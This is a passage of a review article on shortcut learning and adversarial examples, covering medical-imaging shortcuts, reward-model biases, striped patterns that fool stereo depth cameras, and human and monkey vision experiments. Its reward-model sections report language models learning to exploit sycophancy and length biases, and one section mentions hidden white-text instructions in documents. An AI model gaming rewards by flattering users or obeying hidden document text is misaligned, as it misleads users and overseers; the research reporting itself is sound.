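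*SHORTKIT-ML* lists other documented cases, including models that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Drains are used to treat that condition, so a model that relies on them may miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Some cues are invisible to radiologists. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reviews evidence that a patient's sex, age or race can act as an unintended predictor in several kinds of scan.

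The typical loss of accuracy seems to be smaller than in the COVID-19 case. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that all six models reviewed did worse on outside data. AUC fell slightly, and the largest drops were often in specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly clears. Six models are too few to establish a typical figure, and not every drop is due to a shortcut. For example, one model was trained on younger patients than those in the outside test.

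Researchers have also begun to look for shortcuts inside the networks. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) aims to locate the parts of a chest X-ray model that read codes stamped on the image. This matters because developers often train a model at a large hospital and then transfer it to small clinics whose scanners stamp a different code or none.

### Word overlap and artefacts in older language models

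Early evidence of shortcuts in language tasks came largely from tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Models often relied on how many words the two sentences shared, which usually helps but can mislead. For example, "The nurse thanked the doctor" uses the same words as "The doctor thanked the nurse" but does not follow from it.

Annotation artefacts caused a related problem. The people who wrote the test sentences had habits, such as adding "not" to create a contradiction, so a model could often guess the label from the second sentence alone. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) credits the word-overlap finding to 2019 work by McCoy and others, and studies overlap as one of five biases in newer systems.

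### Length, tone and agreement in reward models

Those newer systems are reward models, networks that score answers to a question. Developers use the scores to train language models, so a shortcut in the reward model can change how a language model writes. In the usual design, if two answers score r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first is the better one is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If padding adds one point to the score of an answer that is otherwise as good as its rival, the reward model assigns a 0.73 probability to the padded answer being preferred.

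Length is the best-known bias, but longer answers often contain more useful information, so a correlation between length and reward doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews findings that scores rise with length when the extra words are informative, and that the relation flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

The evidence on confident tone is cleaner, because researchers can change the stated confidence and nothing else. The same review cites a 2025 study by Leng and others in which reward models gave the same answer a higher score when it ended with a higher confidence figure. A 2026 study by Fein and others found that reward models can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one.

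Not every reward model has these preferences. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, includes a small test of two models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means the model rewards the trait.

| Trait added to the answer | Skywork | ArmoRM | Pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
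| Length | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Confidence | −2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
| Formatting | −0.95 | +0.91 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | −5.82 | −11.92 | 2 |

Two or three pairs are far too few to estimate the size of these effects, although most are enormous by the usual conventions. When the score differences happen to be similar, their standard deviation is tiny and d becomes huge. For repetition, which the library tested with a single pair, d was infinite. The table is still a useful warning against assuming that all reward models favour confidence and heavy formatting.

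Its last row also conflicts with better evidence. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took questions that contained a misconception, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for a significant portion of the questions. This result is based on 128 answers per question, so it deserves more weight than one based on two pairs.

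A reward model might also score a wrong answer higher because it cannot identify the right one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) rules this out by keeping only the questions on which the model scored the correct answer higher without a user's suggestion, and then adding one. The paper treats sycophancy as one of the harder biases to remove. For these biases, the direction in the model's activations that represents the bias lines up with the direction that determines the reward, so deleting the bias direction also damages the reward direction.

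Correcting one bias may also shift exploitation to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Beigi and others found that sycophancy and excess length occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representation. A language model trained to exploit only one also came to exploit the other more.

These results do not automatically apply to automated graders, which are usually general language models prompted to compare answers. A grader's choice can also depend on which answer comes first, as can the choice of an AI agent shopping among products. Showing the grader the same pair in both orders tests for this directly. An unbiased grader should pick the same answer both times, rather than whichever answer is in a particular position.

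### Striped patterns and the estimate of distance

People can also use physical objects to exploit the features that machines rely on. In September 2026, researchers at the University of Florida, working with two universities in Japan, announced that repeated patterns such as stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge distance. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes the work, which the team planned to present at a computer security conference that November.

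The weakness affects stereo cameras, which estimate depth from two viewpoints. The system finds the same point in both images and measures how far its position shifts from one image to the other, a quantity called disparity. Depth is inversely proportional to disparity, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains:

z = f b / d.

Here z is the distance to the point, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, b is the distance between the cameras and d is the disparity. If b is 0.3 metres and f is 1,000 pixels, a car 15 metres away has a disparity of 20 pixels. If the car has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the system can easily match a stripe in one image to its neighbour in the other. It then measures a disparity of 30 or 10 pixels and calculates that the car is 10 or 30 metres away, respectively.

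In the main physical demonstration, the Florida researchers projected a pattern like a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it really was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team also ran simulations and used a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled test site. The university's account does not separate simulated from physical results, and it omits error rates and whether a moving car actually braked. It is evidence that a projected pattern can corrupt a real system's depth estimate, but it is not enough to estimate how often this would cause a dangerous manoeuvre on the road.

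*DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated textures that worked in digital tests performed poorly as physical patches. Adding regular gaps between the textures, which made the patches striped, made them much more effective. The striped patches fooled two leading depth networks and a commercial Intel RealSense camera.

In the other study, *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), researchers drove an unmanned ground vehicle towards patches made of repeated blocks. The vehicle stopped two metres away and collected about 144 pairs of images per test, which the researchers gave to two depth networks. The cameras and patches were real, but the vehicle had no separate depth sensor, so the researchers also had to estimate the correct depths from the images.

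Whether this counts as a learned shortcut is debatable. The Florida team found the same weakness in conventional algorithms, which do not learn from data, so training can't be the whole cause. Both kinds of system use similar appearance as evidence that two patches show the same point, and this evidence is unreliable when patterns repeat. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, argues that adding more training examples would not address the root cause. Her team instead changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid false matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. She also notes that an ordinary fence can cause the same problem without an attacker.

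### Why hidden instructions are a different problem

Hidden instructions in documents can look like another case of a machine responding to something people miss. For example, a person can't see white text on a white page, but text-extraction software passes it to a language model with the rest of the document.

In this case the person and the model receive different inputs. Showing the person the extracted text removes the difference, because the words mean the same to both. With a faint adversarial perturbation, however, a person can look at exactly the same pixels as the network and still see nothing that would justify its answer. A developer can deal with invisible text by giving the model only what is visible on the page, but that would not stop a classifier from using a hospital token that everyone can see. Whether a model should obey instructions inside a document at all is a separate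 question about how a system distinguishes its user's requests from the material it is reading.

### What observation can miss

The published cases can't show how common shortcuts are, because they are a biased sample of the shortcuts in use. People usually investigate when accuracy falls, so a shortcut that works everywhere can escape notice. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in much the same way in both of their data sets. A network could use that difference and still pass a test at a new hospital. On the other hand, auditors often choose data that look suspicious, and the early COVID-19 collections were close to the worst possible.

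A model can contain information about the hospital without using it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between encoding a cue and relying on it, and recommends changing the suspected cue while keeping the medical content the same. In the study by Zech and colleagues, a network's ability to identify the hospital showed only that the information was available. Changing the disease rates provided the evidence that pneumonia classifiers exploited it.

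*RoentMod* divides the methods for finding shortcuts in medical images into heatmaps, shortcut testing and counterfactual editing, which changes part of an image to see whether the network's answer changes. Edits give the most direct evidence about a single image, but an unnatural edit can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, which is why the random patches in the marker experiment were important.

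Even when a model is shown to rely on which hospital an X-ray came from, that reliance can be reasonable. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and pneumonia may really have been more common among them. A doctor there could reasonably take that into account. The same assumption would be wrong at an outpatient clinic, and the clinic would have no warning that a model had learned it from the appearance of the images.

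## Experiments on human vision

For several years most researchers assumed that people were immune to adversarial perturbations. This is hard to test because nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, so experimenters have to build perturbations against networks and see whether they transfer to people. People also recognise the main object in a photograph so easily that a faint perturbation is unlikely to change their answer. To get around this, experimenters have shown pictures for a fraction of a second or asked questions that people cannot answer just by recognising the main object.

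### Brief exposures

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten ImageNet networks at once to make the perturbations more likely to transfer. They added a layer to the front of each network to blur the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does, so that the attack could not depend on detail people would miss. The attack could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness steps out of 255 (ε = 32), enough for people to notice the noise.

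Thirty-eight people took part, each completing between 140 and 950 trials. A picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, ten high-contrast random patterns followed, and the participant pressed one of two buttons to say what the picture showed. Each session used one pair of categories (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage), and the attack pushed each picture towards the other category in the pair.

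Because any noise might make a picture harder to recognise, Elsayed and colleagues included a control in which they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. This keeps the amount and kind of noise but destroys its alignment with the picture. On two networks not used to build the attack, the unflipped perturbations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of answers.

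People also made more mistakes with the aligned noise than with the flipped noise. Accuracy was lower for 22 of 35 people on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on the vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an average increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points, but its first experiment uses these same data, so it is not a replication.

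Participants might mistake a perturbed cat for a dog even if it doesn't look like one, because those who can't make out the picture have to guess between the two answers. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added trials on which both answers were wrong. For example, they might perturb a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog", with a slightly larger budget of 40, and offer only "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, people chose the targeted category more than half the time. Damage to the picture cannot easily explain a preference between two wrong answers, so this is the study's best evidence that the perturbation carried some information about the target. The preference was reliable among quick responses but not among slow ones.

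With more time, people generally saw the right object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which have little time to work during a brief flash, may make people more robust. They also suggest that people may still be vulnerable, but to perturbations that can't be found using networks without such connections. Veerabadran and colleagues ran a version of the cat and dog test without a time limit on 50 other people and still found some effect. The error rate was 13.5% with aligned noise and 8.9% with flipped noise. But at ε = 32 the aligned noise may simply hide the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, and Veerabadran and colleagues accept that this could also explain part of the original effect.

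### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could predict a network's strange answers. They recruited 1,800 participants for eight experiments, most of which involved guessing what a machine had called each picture. The pictures included abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects (such as a golden blob labelled "bagel"), coloured static, altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading textures.

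Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants beat chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often participants agreed with the machine. The two measures give very different impressions.

| Pictures and choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
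| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: match a label to one of 8 pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: 9 choices | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner: 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
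| Textured objects: 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The first measure counts anyone who beats chance by any margin. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, random guessing gives one match on average, so two matches are enough. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. The actual figures, 88% and 90%, are much higher, so the agreement was real, but none of the 335 people in those two experiments matched the machine on even half of the pictures.

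Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels that didn't fit a picture's colour or general shape, so they showed ten of the patterns to 200 new participants, with four labels for each. Half the participants saw the network's label among three random ones, and the other half saw it among three that suited the picture about as well. For example, the network had labelled a bright orange curve a "volcano", and the competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random and 28.5% of the time when they were competing ones, where chance was 25%. The network had been more than 99% confident in its answer with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

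Zhou and Firestone anticipated this objection, so in their second experiment they had people choose between the machine's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". People still picked the first choice 61.6% of the time. Dujmović and colleagues reply that a network with 99% confidence in one label has almost no confidence in any other, so its second choice may not be the hardest alternative for a person.

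Their method has the opposite weakness, because they picked the competing labels by eye to be as tempting as possible. Random labels raise agreement and tempting ones lower it, so neither 49.8% nor 28.5% is a neutral measure of how similarly people and networks see. The difference between the two figures is more informative, because it shows that people's answers depended heavily on the alternatives. This suggests that the pictures narrowed the possibilities without identifying one object.

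Agreement between people and the network also depended on the choice of pictures. In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues took the same ten categories and used either the pattern that earlier participants had found most like the category or the one they had found least like it. Agreement was well above chance for the first set and below chance for the second, although the network was equally confident about both. Pictures that fooled at least nine of ten networks were no easier for people to interpret than the others. The team also generated new static images with a standard attack, and none produced agreement reliably above chance. Zhou and Firestone's static images had produced more agreement, perhaps because many contain a small object-like shape near the centre.

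These experiments don't establish whether faint perturbations of ordinary photographs affect people, because almost all of the pictures were either synthetic or visibly altered. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in a well-known picture of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon. They pointed out that some such perturbations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor. In those cases people miss the perturbation because of the limits of the eye or the screen, which reveals little about how they recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that many successful attacks change features people can easily see but disregard, such as an object's colour or pose.

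### Paired pictures and unlimited time

In their next three experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller perturbations with no time limit. They showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both versions stayed on the screen until the participant chose. Since the main object was the same in both, it could not explain the choice.

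The perturbations came from an attack on six networks at once. The search included random rotations, shifts and changes of scale because online participants would have different screens and sit at different distances from them. The perturbations were limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps. About 390 people in North America took part in each experiment, and each person judged 96 image pairs. Another eight trials had obvious answers, to screen out inattentive participants.

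Every pair in these experiments leaves some other explanation open, so the team used three kinds.

| Experiment | The two versions | Strength of the design | Confound it leaves open | Predicted version chosen (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like or less cat-like to the networks | The question makes sense | One version may just be sharper | 53–55% |
| 3 | Another object pushed towards "cat", or the same perturbation mirrored left to right | Both contain the same amount and kind of noise | The noise may be easier to see in one version | 55–57% |
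| 4 | Another object pushed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | The answer has to depend on the question | The question makes little sense | 55–57% |

The confound in the third experiment was partly real. In a separate test, people found the unmirrored versions more distorted, but further analysis indicated that they had not based their choices on distortion.

The fourth experiment is the most convincing. In some blocks of trials, participants chose which of two pictures was more like a cat, and in others, which was more like a truck. A participant who always preferred the sharper or noisier picture would give the same answer to both questions and so score 50% overall. Participants may well have found it hard to decide which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, and may have interpreted the question in different ways, but this confusion should weaken the effect, not create it.

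The effect grew with the perturbation budget and appeared for every target category in all three experiments. Pictures that strongly affected a network that was not used to create the perturbations also tended to affect people more, although the correlations were weak (between 0.13 and 0.29). Participants made few mistakes when naming the object in a single altered picture, even at ε = 16. The perturbations therefore shifted people's comparisons without changing what they thought the pictures showed.

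### How 52% can be a reliable result

In Veerabadran and colleagues' fourth experiment, people chose the predicted picture on about 52% of trials at ε = 2. A neural network that the researchers had not used to build the attack chose it on 85.3%.

A simple model makes the difference easier to judge. Suppose the perturbation decides the answer on a share p of trials, and the choice is random on the rest. The predicted picture is then chosen with probability

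p + (1 − p)/2.

If the perturbation decides a fraction p of trials and the rest are random guesses between two options, the choice it favors is made (1 + p)/2 of the time. Under this model, p is 4% for the human rate of 52% and about 71% for the network's 85.3%. Nobody knows whether human choices divide into decided and random trials, but the model gives an idea of how much less the perturbation influences people.

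An effect of this size can still be reliable because the experiment collected so many choices. If the 96 pairs were spread evenly over the four budgets, each of the 389 participants judged 24 pairs at ε = 2, or about 9,300 altogether. With pure guessing, the overall share would have a standard error of

0.5 / √9,300 ≈ 0.005,

or half a percentage point. A result two points above 50% is about four standard errors away, which would be very unlikely by chance. The published test, which compares participants rather than single choices, gives a similar value of 3.45.

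Guessing on 24 pairs gives a score with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so a shift of two points would be very hard to detect in one person's answers. Such a shift is about 0.2 standard deviations, close to the reported effect size of 0.18. The average effect can therefore be reliable even if no participant could notice it in their own choices.

Part of the gap between people and networks may come from lapses of attention, which pull people's scores towards 50%. Veerabadran and colleagues think other differences matter more. People learn from richer experience than a collection of photographs, use vision for more than naming things, and represent scenes in three dimensions. The visual cortex also has many feedback connections, which most image classifiers lack. Studies have found that adding some of these properties to networks makes them more robust, but this is only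 indirect evidence about why people are more robust than networks.

### Which networks' perturbations affect people

A fifth experiment compared two kinds of network to investigate what people and machines have in common. Convolutional networks borrow some of their structure from the visual system, unlike vision transformers, which use an operation called self-attention to combine information from anywhere in the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues used each kind to perturb the same photograph at ε = 16 and asked participants which version looked more like the target.

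People clearly preferred the transformers' versions, with an effect size of 0.91. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people were slightly more likely to choose the picture whose perturbation had the stronger edges (correlation 0.16). The transformers also relied somewhat more on shape, as people do. But when the team tested the two kinds of perturbation separately, both shifted people's responses in the predicted direction. The shift was 2.5 points for transformers and 1.5 for convolutional networks, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

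If perturbations from a design unlike the brain work at least as well on people, resemblance to the brain's wiring is unlikely to be the main reason they work. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This agrees with Ilyas and colleagues' argument that non-robust features belong to the data, but adds that people may be somewhat sensitive to them too.

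Elsayed and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person seem more or less trustworthy, as do Veerabadran and colleagues, but neither team tested it. Their targets were all animals, vegetables and everyday objects. Shifting people's choices by a few points when they judge which of two pictures looks more like a cat doesn't show that a perturbation could change what they think of a person.

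### Perturbations from robust networks

Perturbations from adversarially trained networks have much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared an ordinary ResNet50 with three versions adversarially trained at different budgets. They attacked each network and showed 119 people online the resulting pictures for 200 milliseconds each. Participants chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

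The largest change allowed to a picture in the main comparisons had an ℓ2 norm of 30, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The team chose this limit because random changes of that size don't stop people from recognising a photograph. Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, so the altered picture is much closer to its original than to most other pictures.

Perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected people, but with those from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of human answers no longer named the original animal. In a targeted version of the test, people chose the category the experimenters had picked in advance about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The 90% and 60% figures are corrected for careless answers. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target animal had no such effect within the same budget.

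Several checks suggest that the result is general. Varying the exposure between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. The targeted attack succeeded 51% of the time on pictures of the same animals from another source, 55% on miscellaneous photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% when it started from random noise. Pushing a picture towards two animals at once, such as a frog and a bird, often divided people's answers between them.

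People's response to random noise poorly predicted what other perturbations they can withstand, as is also true of a linear classifier. The effect of a perturbation depended on its source as well as its size, since equally large perturbations generated from the ordinary network had little effect. An attack on an adversarially trained network has to alter the network's more robust features, which seem to be closer to the ones people use.

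The budget is difficult to compare with Veerabadran and colleagues' because it limits the overall change to a picture rather than the change to each pixel. Spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, a length of 30 is about 20 brightness steps per value, a little more than the largest budget in the paired experiments. But an ℓ2 attack can change some values more than others, and if it altered only a tenth of them, each could move by about 62 steps. These pictures can therefore look obviously different from the originals, and their distance from the originals does not measure how hard the change is to see.

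The ordinary network's failure to steer people is consistent with the small effect that Veerabadran and colleagues found. They used six networks together to make their perturbations, and asked people to compare two versions of one picture. Asking people to choose among nine animals, when the right one is plainly visible, would probably not reveal a shift of two percentage points.

People still needed a perturbation about twice as large to be disrupted as much as a similar robust network. Robust networks also categorise some pictures differently from people, as Reznik and colleagues found using images on which several such networks disagreed. Adversarial training makes a network's sensitivities more like human ones, but not identical to them.

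### Neural responses in monkeys

If robust networks can predict which small changes alter people's judgements, they may also predict how those changes affect neurons. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tested this in three macaques. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. Each experiment followed a two-day procedure:

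1. Show the monkey at least 10,000 photographs and record the responses at about ten sites, each of which usually picks up several neurons.
2. Overnight, fit an adversarially trained ResNet50 to predict those responses.
3. Use the fitted network to perturb new photographs so that they should raise activity at chosen sites and leave the others alone.
4. Show the monkey the original and altered photographs the next day and compare the responses.

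The team measured changes in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to ordinary photographs. A range of 4σ covers nearly all of a site's normal activity. In one experiment, the team targeted three sites one at a time and raised their average activity by 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ, while the other sites changed little. The first site normally produced 54 to 294 spikes per second but averaged 514 for the altered pictures.

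Raising several sites together in a chosen pattern was harder. The intended change averaged 2.7σ, about two and a half times the unintended change. The fitted network consistently predicted better results than the monkeys' brains produced. It also predicted that no single perturbation would work on every photograph, so the perturbations in these experiments were specific to each photograph. For classifiers, however, researchers have found universal perturbations.

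The researchers judged by eye that the altered photographs were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, but they didn't test this formally. The monkeys only had to keep looking at a dot, so the experiment provides no evidence about what they perceived. Many different patterns of activity in this part of the brain may go with the same visual experience. If so, a perturbation could have a large effect on neurons but little or none on what an animal sees or does.

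### Models of the human visual cortex

That possibility matters for *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (2025), which used perturbations to judge how well networks model the human brain. McNeal and Ratan Murty used existing scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs, and focused on three brain regions that respond especially to faces, bodies and places. For each of 14 networks, and for several adversarially trained ones, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a region's response from the network's internal features.

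The networks predicted the scans about equally well but reacted very differently to small perturbations. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 5, which a pilot test suggested was below what people can detect, could drastically change an ordinary network's predicted response, while random noise of the same size barely changed it. Perturbations built against one ordinary network had little effect on the others, so the directions of greatest sensitivity appear to differ between these networks.

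Adversarially trained networks needed larger changes to the picture, but those changes transferred better and made visual sense. The attack raised the predicted response of the face region by making part of the picture look more like a face, and that of the place region by turning people into background. McNeal and Ratan Murty conclude that robust networks are more faithful models of how the brain encodes images close to a given picture.

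McNeal and Ratan Murty partly assume that a change people can't see should not alter the brain's response much, so a model whose predictions jump must be wrong. The monkey experiments give reason to doubt this assumption, since perturbations that looked negligible drove neurons beyond their usual range. The poor transfer between ordinary networks is better evidence of error in the models, because they can't all be right if each is sensitive to different changes. McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan anyone looking at the altered pictures, which would be the direct test.

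Other researchers have trained networks to imitate brain activity and measured whether this makes them robust. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined networks that were each trained to match one of seven regions along the human visual pathway. Those matched to later regions resisted attacks better. Networks trained on brain responses paired with the wrong pictures did not show the same gains, so the information in the recordings must have mattered.

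One explanation for why imitating the brain makes networks more robust was that it makes them rely on coarser patterns, and the correlations seemed to support this. Robustness correlated almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.98) with reliance on a narrow band of medium detail that people need to recognise objects, and it also rose with reliance on the coarsest patterns. But when Shao and colleagues trained networks directly to use the medium band, robustness did not improve and sometimes fell. Training them to use coarse patterns helped only modestly, even though it changed their reliance much more than imitating the brain had. The preference for certain levels of detail is therefore probably a by-product of learning more human-like features, and it is still unknown why those features are robust.

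### Pictures at the boundary between categories

People can disagree about what an ambiguous picture shows, but the experiments described so far treat them as alike. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make handwritten digits that lie between two categories for a network, or that two networks classify differently, for example as a 3 and a 7. They then asked people which digit they saw. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 pictures. For nearly 80% of the pictures, at least 80% of the answers were one or the other of the two intended digits.

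Ordinary networks were bad at predicting which pictures people would disagree about. For one network, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after further training on the human answers. Additional training on one person's answers improved the prediction of that person's choices by about five percentage points, and helped for 241 of the 246 people.

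In a final test, Wei and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 18 people and generated pictures of digits meant to make two particular people disagree. Compared with the earlier pictures, the two chose different target digits about 3 percentage points more often. When they did choose different targets, each chose the digit intended for them about 12 percentage points more often.

So a network can learn something about how one person's judgements differ from another's, though images tailored to one person have only a small advantage over general-purpose ones. The images are newly generated digits, most of them ambiguous by design, so a person who reads a shape halfway between a 3 and a 7 as a 7 is not making a mistake. The experiment doesn't show that a faint change to a clear photograph could be tailored to an individual.

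### Whether such perturbations still exploit non-robust features

The experiments with small budgets suggest that non-robust features are not entirely meaningless to people, although they are often described that way. This is consistent with the formal definition of Ilyas and colleagues, which depends only on the feature, the data and the budget. A feature could meet that definition and still slightly influence human judgement.

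It is less certain that people and networks respond to the same feature. A perturbation changes thousands of pixels, so it can affect many features at once. A faint pattern might reverse a network's answer while a few strengthened edges make the picture look slightly more like a cat to a person. The link between edges and people's preferences in the fifth experiment of Veerabadran and colleagues is consistent with this. Researchers could test this possibility by removing the edges from a perturbation and checking whether its effects on people and networks shrink together.

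The larger perturbations of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo raise a different problem, because almost any feature is non-robust if the budget is big enough. Suppose the visible shape of a dog has a usefulness of 0.8, and each unit of ℓ2 budget lets an adversary lower that by 0.05. Its robust usefulness is then 0.65 at a budget of 3 and −0.7 at a budget of 30. At the larger budget the shape counts as non-robust, even though people use it and the designer intended the model to use it too. The term therefore identifies something strange about machines only when the budget is too small to change what the picture shows.

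The definition also keeps the original label y after the picture has changed. This is reasonable at ε = 2, where people still see an omelette, but much less so when most people who look at an altered photograph of a dog report some other animal. A network that gives the same answer as those people may not have made a mistake, as with some of the tiny photographs that Bartoldson and colleagues tested.

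Elsayed and colleagues recognised this difficulty. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label people had given the original photograph, and relied on viewers with unlimited time to confirm that the object was still the same. They warned that trying to fool people without a time limit would require a standard of truth other than human labels. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo showed their pictures for at most 800 milliseconds, so their results leave open whether people were misled or had correctly described a changed picture. It would help to have new participants look for as long as they liked and describe the pictures without a list of categories. People would go back to saying "dog" if the brief view had misled them, but would still describe a frog if the perturbation had changed the content of the picture. In that case, the original label would no longer be the right standard for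 either people or networks.

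## Experiments on cues, choice and persuasion in people

Very faint perturbations shift people's judgements of pictures only slightly. People also respond to things they can easily see or read but would never give as a reason for a choice. A cue is a perceptible property that someone uses as a quick guide to a judgement, such as a speaker's confident tone or an item's place on a table. Psychologists have studied such cues for decades, though some of their most famous results have not held up.

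### Exaggerated cues

The clearest demonstrations come from animals. A herring gull chick begs for food by pecking at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill. In the 1940s the biologist Niko Tinbergen and his students tested which features mattered by showing chicks a series of models. A thin red rod with three white bands near the tip drew about a quarter more pecks than an accurate plaster model of a gull's head. Tinbergen called an object that triggers a stronger response than the real thing a supernormal stimulus. Oystercatchers will try to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own.

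Tinbergen adjusted some of his published counts on the colour of the spot to make separate experiments comparable. Carel ten Cate and colleagues repeated the colour experiment in 2009 and confirmed that chicks prefer red.

A gull chick's preference for red, narrow, moving objects works because almost the only such object near it is a bill. No gull has a bill as red and thin as the chick would prefer, so the preference never lost a chick a meal, and natural selection did not correct it. Writers often describe sweets and cosmetics as supernormal stimuli for people. That is plausible, but people also learn from experience and from one another, which makes the cue responsible much harder to isolate.

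### When a cue is worth using

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that people rarely perceive what they want to know directly. They rely on cues that go with it in their usual surroundings, and a cue's value depends on how reliable that link is. In 1996 Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein used a simple measure of this for choices between two options:

v = R / (R + W).

R is the number of pairs in which the cue favours the right option, and W is the number in which it favours the wrong one. In one of their examples, people had to say which of two German cities had more inhabitants, and the cue was whether a city had a football team in the top league. When only one city had a team, that city was the larger in 87% of pairs. This is a usefulness of 0.74 on the scale that Ilyas and colleagues use for features.

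Relying on football therefore makes sense if someone draws the cities at random, but a person who chooses the pairs can make the cue fail every time. For example, Kaiserslautern, with about 100,000 people, had a top team in those years, while Essen, with about 600,000, did not.

People also use cues that have no validity, and may not know it. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The stockings were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. They gave reasons such as the knit, and nobody mentioned position. When the experimenters suggested that position might have influenced them, almost everyone denied it. The shoppers tended to inspect the stockings from left to right, so the real influence may have been the order of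 inspection, which nobody gave as a reason either.

### Two routes to persuasion

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model is the best-known theory of when people weigh arguments and when they rely on cues. On the central route, people think about the content of a message, and strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones. On the peripheral route, they rely on something easier to judge, such as the speaker's expertise. Which route dominates depends on whether people are motivated and able to think the message through.

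In 1981 Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested this on students, who heard a proposal to require a major exam for graduation. Some heard that the exam might start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years, too late to affect them. The arguments were strong or weak, and the source was either a high-school class or an expert commission on education. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source.

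A 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo varied the number and quality of arguments given to students. When the issue didn't affect the students, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. When it did affect them, nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three, but nine weak ones persuaded them less than three. People can therefore judge a list of arguments by its content or treat its length as a sign that there are many good reasons for the proposal.

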